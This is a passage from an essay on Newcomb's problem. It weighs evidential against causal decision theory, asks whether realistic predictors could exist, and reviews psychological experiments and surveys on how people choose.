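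Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper inferred from the rationality of two-boxing that agents should maximise causal expected utility. If Spencer and Wells are right, that inference fails, because one can accept that two-boxing is rational and still reject the causal rule. Selective Causal Decision Theory also recommends two boxes in the ordinary problem but departs from the causal rule elsewhere. A causal theorist needs a further argument that the original rule is better than these alternatives, and Newcomb's problem can't provide one because they all recommend two-boxing.

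Spencer and Wells still rely on a comparison with an option the agent doesn't take. An agent who knows that two-boxing has the higher actual value knows they would be $1,000 poorer if they took only one box. They can know this without assigning a probability to any counterfactual about the million.

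## Whether the problem could arise, and how people reason about it

Spencer and Wells, like almost everyone else in this dispute, rely on a judgement about what someone facing the two boxes should do. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could be in that position. If they are right, our judgements about the case may be a poor guide to which rule of choice is correct.

### Doubts that anyone could face the choice

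The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation has all the features we naturally read into the story. Ahmed defends one-boxing, but he wrote, in a passage Neal quotes, that a situation with a predictor who is right 90% of the time "never has faced and never will face any real person".

A rule meant to cover every possible decision should give the right answer even in cases that never happen, so the rarity of brilliant predictors isn't much of an objection. José Luis Bermúdez raised a more serious objection in 2018. He argued that none of the real-life situations offered as Newcomb problems was one. He also challenged anyone who uses the problem against evidential theories to describe a case fully and explain how a *rational* decision-maker could have the conditional probabilities the case requires. If no rational agent could have them, Jeffrey's rule would never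 recommend taking one box to a rational agent, and the argument against the rule would fail.

### Credences about one's own acts

The American philosopher Isaac Levi had a different doubt about those probabilities. He held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that an agent who regards itself as free to choose between two acts can't also have a credence that it will perform one of them. He argued from bets, which philosophers often use to measure credence. If someone offers the agent a bet that it will take one box, the agent can accept at almost any odds and then win by taking one box. The odds it accepts therefore depend on its plans and don't measure how likely it thought the act was.

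If Levi was right, P(one box) has no value while the agent deliberates, so the ratio P(million and one box) / P(one box) has no value either. An evidential theorist could respond by taking the conditional probability from the predictor's record instead of calculating it from a ratio. Accounts of deliberation in stages would be harder to defend, because they require the agent's credence about its own act to change as it thinks.

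James Joyce replied in 2002 that causal decision theory doesn't force agents to predict their own acts. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has the higher U whatever the agent thinks it will do. Joyce also rejected the argument from bets. A bet that gives the agent a new reason to act is a bad way to measure its belief, but this doesn't show that the agent has no belief. He thought that agents need beliefs about their own decisions to decide at all, and that these beliefs are self-fulfilling, because believing that one has decided to do something helps bring it about.

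Joyce's point about measurement seems right, since someone who is still choosing between staying in and going out can be fairly sure they will stay in. His account also does not remove the conflict between the two rules. Even if the agent may believe anything it likes about its own act, the predictor's record still supports a high credence in the million given one-boxing and a low credence given two-boxing.

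### A predictor with ordinary information

Neal responds to Bermúdez's challenge with a predictor who knows only ordinary facts about people, such as their birthplace, their height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. The predictor sorts participants into categories and finds out how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, a population of 1,000 would divide as follows.

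| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First category (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Second category (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

The obvious method is to predict that each person will do what most people in their category do. The predictor would then be right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). But Neal requires the same accuracy, R, for one-boxers and two-boxers.

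To even out the two rates, the predictor also predicts one-boxing for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the first category. This adds about 6 correct predictions among the one-boxers and removes about 106 among the two-boxers. The predictor is now correct for about 77% of each group. At R = 0.77, one-boxing has a news value of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000, so the evidential and causal rules disagree.

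Another example, with three categories, gives an R of about 0.71. A third example gives 0.94, because all the one-boxers belong to a single category that contains a tenth of the population. Neal invented all these proportions to illustrate the method.

Measuring them would take some deceit, because people may not do what they say they would do. The predictor would have to convince a sample of people that it already had a certain accuracy, watch what they chose, and work out what accuracy their choices allowed. If that didn't match the accuracy it had claimed, it would try again with new people and a different claim. Neal admits that the two might not match at any accuracy above the threshold of 0.5005, but he thinks this unlikely, since most other human habits differ between groups.

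### What a participant may know

The harder requirement is that, given either act, nothing else a participant knows should change how likely they think the prediction is to be right. Neal illustrates how this can fail with a game show imagined by Viger, Hefer and Viger in 2019. A predictor called Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant's classmates have just scoffed at someone for taking one box, so she can work out that Cassandra expects philosophy students to take both, and that her opaque box is empty. She then learns nothing more about the box from her own choice, and under Jeffrey's rule she should take both.

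A participant who doesn't know which category they belong to can treat themselves as a random member of the population, so their credence that the predictor is right is exactly R whichever act they suppose they perform. For a participant who knows their category, the choice can still be evidence about the prediction if they have little idea how people in that category choose. Taking one box is then some evidence that people like them tend to take one box, and so that the predictor expected it.

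Neal calculated how far a participant's credence would then depart from R. Each row below is one of his examples with R = 0.7. The last column, which follows from his figures, shows how much the news value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing.

| What the participant knows | Credence that the predictor is right, given one box | The same, given both boxes | One-boxing's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
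| Not their own category | 0.700 | 0.700 | $399,000 |
| Their category, which contains 20% of people | 0.631 | 0.631 | $261,000 |
| Their category, and a private trait that 20% of people share | 0.562 | 0.562 | $123,000 |
| Their category, which contains 20% of people, with a prior opinion that two-boxing is commoner | 0.769 | 0.287 | $55,000 |

Only the top row meets Neal's requirement exactly, but one-boxing has the higher news value in every row. Let a be the participant's credence that the predictor is right given one-boxing, and b the same for two-boxing. One-boxing is better news when

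a × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − b) × $1,000,000

which simplifies to a + b > 1.001. The two rules therefore conflict in many cases that fall short of Neal's strict conditions, and this makes his position stronger than he claims.

These cases bear on Bermúdez's challenge because Neal describes the mechanism fully and explains why the participant's act is evidence about the prediction. He also answers Eells's objection that rational people's choices would reveal nothing once they knew their own motives. Neal says the participants can't all be perfectly rational, because then they would all make the same choice and there would be nothing to predict.

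However, the private facts in Neal's model are things like having a headache or having read Nozick's essay. Someone who has just been convinced by the dominance argument knows a fact about themselves that is much more closely tied to their choice. Once they take that into account, they may learn little more about people in their category from reaching for both boxes. Neal sees private knowledge, including knowledge of how one's deliberation is going, as the biggest threat to his scenario. He suggests that the predictor could keep the categories secret, or make them so narrow that a participant's unusual features might be common within them.

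So the challenge is met for participants who regard their own reasoning as typical of their category. Whether careful participants would do so is an empirical question. Mackie's claim that no such situation is conceivable looks too strong. Ahmed's claim is harder to refute, because he was writing about a 90% accurate predictor and Neal doubts that anyone will ever run the experiment.

### One prediction for everybody

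Many people who would smoke in the lesion story still take one box, and Neal hopes to change their minds with an "impersonal" problem. The predictor has found what proportion of the population takes one box, and it makes the same prediction for everyone. If the proportion is more than half, it puts a million in every participant's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants know only that the proportion is either R or 1 − R.

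Suppose that R = 0.8, and that a participant thinks a one-boxing majority and a two-boxing majority equally likely. If the participant is typical, they have a 0.8 chance of taking one box in the first case and 0.2 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one-boxers are the majority, given that this participant takes one box, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives a probability of 0.8 that the majority two-boxes if the participant takes both boxes. One-boxing therefore has a news value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, the same values as with a personal predictor of equal accuracy. But one person's choice doesn't affect what everyone else is like.

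Neal thinks the argument from wealth fails here, because if anyone finds a million, everyone does, and so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. That is true within a single population, but an evidential theorist could reply by pooling two towns of 100 people each, one with 80 one-boxers, where everyone finds a million, and one with 20, where no one does. Across both towns, the one-boxers average $800,000 and the two-boxers $201,000. The argument from wealth then applies again, though it is now easier to see that the one-boxers are richer because of where they live.

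Neal then argues that the ordinary problem has the same structure but more complicated causes. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in their churches, food, reading and perhaps skill at bowling. A predictor uses some of these facts and is right 80% of the time. A participant has no idea which facts matter or how they influence anyone's choice. Neal thinks that if the participant knew all the causal links, taking both boxes would clearly be right whatever those links were, so it should also be right when the participant doesn't know them.

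Ahmed rejects this last step. He holds that the participant faces a different problem after learning the causes, because the act is no longer a sign of what is in the box. The same disagreement arose over the friend who can see the money, so Neal's town won't persuade a committed evidential theorist. But the example does remove the suspicion that two-boxing seems right only because the predictor is mysterious.

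Realistic examples may have the impersonal form. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of an essay collection, Spencer suggests that Newcomb problems might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Neal thinks voting in a large election resembles his impersonal problem, because a voter may take their own decision as a sign of what similar people will do.

### A predictor that simulates the chooser

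Sorting people into categories gives a predictor only limited accuracy. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any possible technology. On a functionalist view, having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, so an accurate simulation would itself be conscious. The agent then can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, as with Newcomb insurance.

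This changes what the causal rule recommends, because the simulation's choice causes the prediction. To see how much it matters, let x be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares how much money the original gets. If it is the simulation, taking one box instead of two puts a million in the box. If it is the original, taking one box loses $1,000. So one-boxing has the higher U when

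x × $1,000,000 > (1 − x) × $1,000

or when x is above about 1 in 1,000. If the agent thinks the two equally likely, one-boxing is ahead by $499,500.

Neal concludes that the causal rule agrees with the evidential one if the predictor simulates the agent. He acknowledges the possible objection that the simulation breaks the conditions of the problem, since the agent's thoughts may affect what is in the box. He also finds that an agent may do best by choosing at random if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

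The conclusion depends on functionalism and on the claim that only a simulation could predict choices almost perfectly. The second claim seems uncertain, because if nearly everybody in each category chose alike, a predictor could be right almost all the time without simulating anyone, although participants might then guess what it had predicted. Neal's argument still gives two-boxers a reason to be careful with stories about infallible predictors. Someone may feel drawn to one box in such a story because they suspect that their choice somehow affects the money.

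### Acting for the sake of a good sign

Psychologists have looked for decisions in which people can get good news about something they can't influence, because we can't learn how people actually choose from philosophers' arguments about the boxes.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. The Stanford University News Service reports that the students thought the study was about rapid changes in temperature and heart rate, and that they kept their arms in the water for as long as they could bear it. Between the two trials, some students were told that people with healthy hearts can tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and others were told that such people tolerate it for a shorter time. On the second trial, the students' times tended to change in the direction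 they had been told signalled a healthy heart.

Holding an arm in cold water for longer doesn't improve anyone's heart, so the students seem to have acted to get good news about theirs. But according to the website Exploring Your Mind, 29 of the 38 denied that the information had influenced them, and 60% of those 29 believed that their hearts were healthy.

In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 students whether they would vote in an imaginary election. More students said they would vote when they had read that turnout among people who shared their views would decide the result than when they had read that other voters would decide it. A single vote had the same effect in both versions, but it was a sign of how like-minded people would behave only in the first.

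The cold-water result doesn't show that people follow Jeffrey's rule. A student who knew that they were forcing themselves to endure the cold would have little reason to take their endurance as a sign of health, so the result may depend on self-deception, which the rule doesn't require. A later study, *Effort denial in self-deception*, found the same combination. Women changed their pain tolerance in the direction that indicated good skin in the future, but their reports of how hard they had tried went in the opposite direction.

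Other experiments suggest that people do distinguish causes from signs when the difference is plain. York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman proposed in 2009 that people treat their own choices as interventions that cut the link between an act and its usual causes. In one experiment, people read that men who do household chores are healthier than men who don't, and then advised a friend who was worried about his health. Some read that chores are good exercise, while others read that men who care about equality both do more chores and eat better. Both groups read about the same correlation, but people were more likely to recommend chores if they had read that chores themselves improve health.

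The two sets of findings may be compatible. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggested that people sometimes choose to see their own intervention as something they merely observe, because this supports a flattering conclusion about themselves. From four experiments in which people tracked dots, they concluded that this happens when the situation is vague enough to allow both views. If so, the same person may reason causally about chores and evidentially about cold water.

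### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested a version of Newcomb's problem in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). As Neal describes it, 40 people answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas on a computer. They then read that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 if the program had predicted that they would choose Box B alone. They also read that 92% of those who had chosen only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who had chosen both.

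With these figures, taking only Box B has a news value of 230 points and taking both boxes has one of 62.5. Of the participants, 65% took one box and 35% took both.

Shafir and Tversky blamed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something without believing that they can. They compared it to their prisoner's dilemma results, in which many people competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky counted this as a failure to think through each possibility. But a player who follows Jeffrey's rule and expects the other to be similar would make the same choices, so calling the pattern a mistake assumes that the evidential theorist is wrong.

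The experiment was also a poor copy of Newcomb's problem. The MIT program didn't exist. Neal points out that the stakes were about a dollar and that participants probably spent little time thinking. Ahmed suspects that participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations, which they already knew about. If so, even by Jeffrey's rule they should have taken both boxes.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer experiments with American adults recruited online. A game-show host offers each participant $1,000. A machine has already transferred $1 million to the participant's bank account if it predicted that they would refuse the offer. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking one box. The table includes earlier figures that the paper collects.

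| Group | People counted | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| First online experiment | 99 | 85% |
| Second online experiment | 92 | 34% |

Three changes from the first online experiment could explain why the majority switched in the second. The researchers added a sentence saying that the machine collected information before the show and based its prediction on that information. They asked participants about all four possible outcomes, rather than only the two in which the machine is right. They also recruited people through a different website.

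According to the paper, people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal link. Thinking about the outcomes in which the machine is wrong reminds them that the money is there or not regardless of what they do, and most then take the thousand. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it, because three things changed at once. The extra questions might also have made the machine's errors seem more likely than they were. In each experiment, the researchers also excluded about 71% of recruits for failing attention checks or comprehension questions, so the results describe an unusually careful minority.

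The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Causal theorists can accept that a two-boxer should hope to learn that they took one box. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken both. They made the choice that causal theorists recommend, but apparently without drawing the distinction between good news and good results that causal theorists use to defend it.

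### What a majority can show

Philosophers are divided too. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Of the 1,071 who answered the question about Newcomb's problem and were familiar enough with it, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 31% gave other answers. Specialists were less divided, with 73% of 48 decision theorists favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Studying the arguments may have persuaded them, but people who already liked the causal arguments may also have been more likely to enter the field.

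This kind of evidence bears on the descriptive claim that people use counterfactual reasoning when they decide. Hagmayer and Sloman's results support the claim for ordinary choices, while the cold-water and voting results suggest that people sometimes respond to what an act indicates. Choices in Newcomb's problem are harder to interpret. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites an argument by the philosopher Dilip Ninan that one-boxers may be reasoning causally while giving a little credence to their choice affecting the box. If someone has credence above 0.001 that taking one box would bring the million and taking both would leave the box empty, one-boxing has the higher U. Taking both boxes, as we saw earlier, does not show that a person considered a counterfactual either.

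These findings support a rule about how people *should* choose only if we add a premise, such as that a good theory of choice should respect what most people find rational. Some decision theorists do treat intuitions about the boxes as evidence. But psychologists have found many situations in which most people choose badly by standards they accept on reflection, and the two online experiments, which differed only slightly, produced opposite majorities. Even if a stable majority chose two boxes, an evidential theorist could still say that most people are wrong, just as causal theorists said when most people took one.
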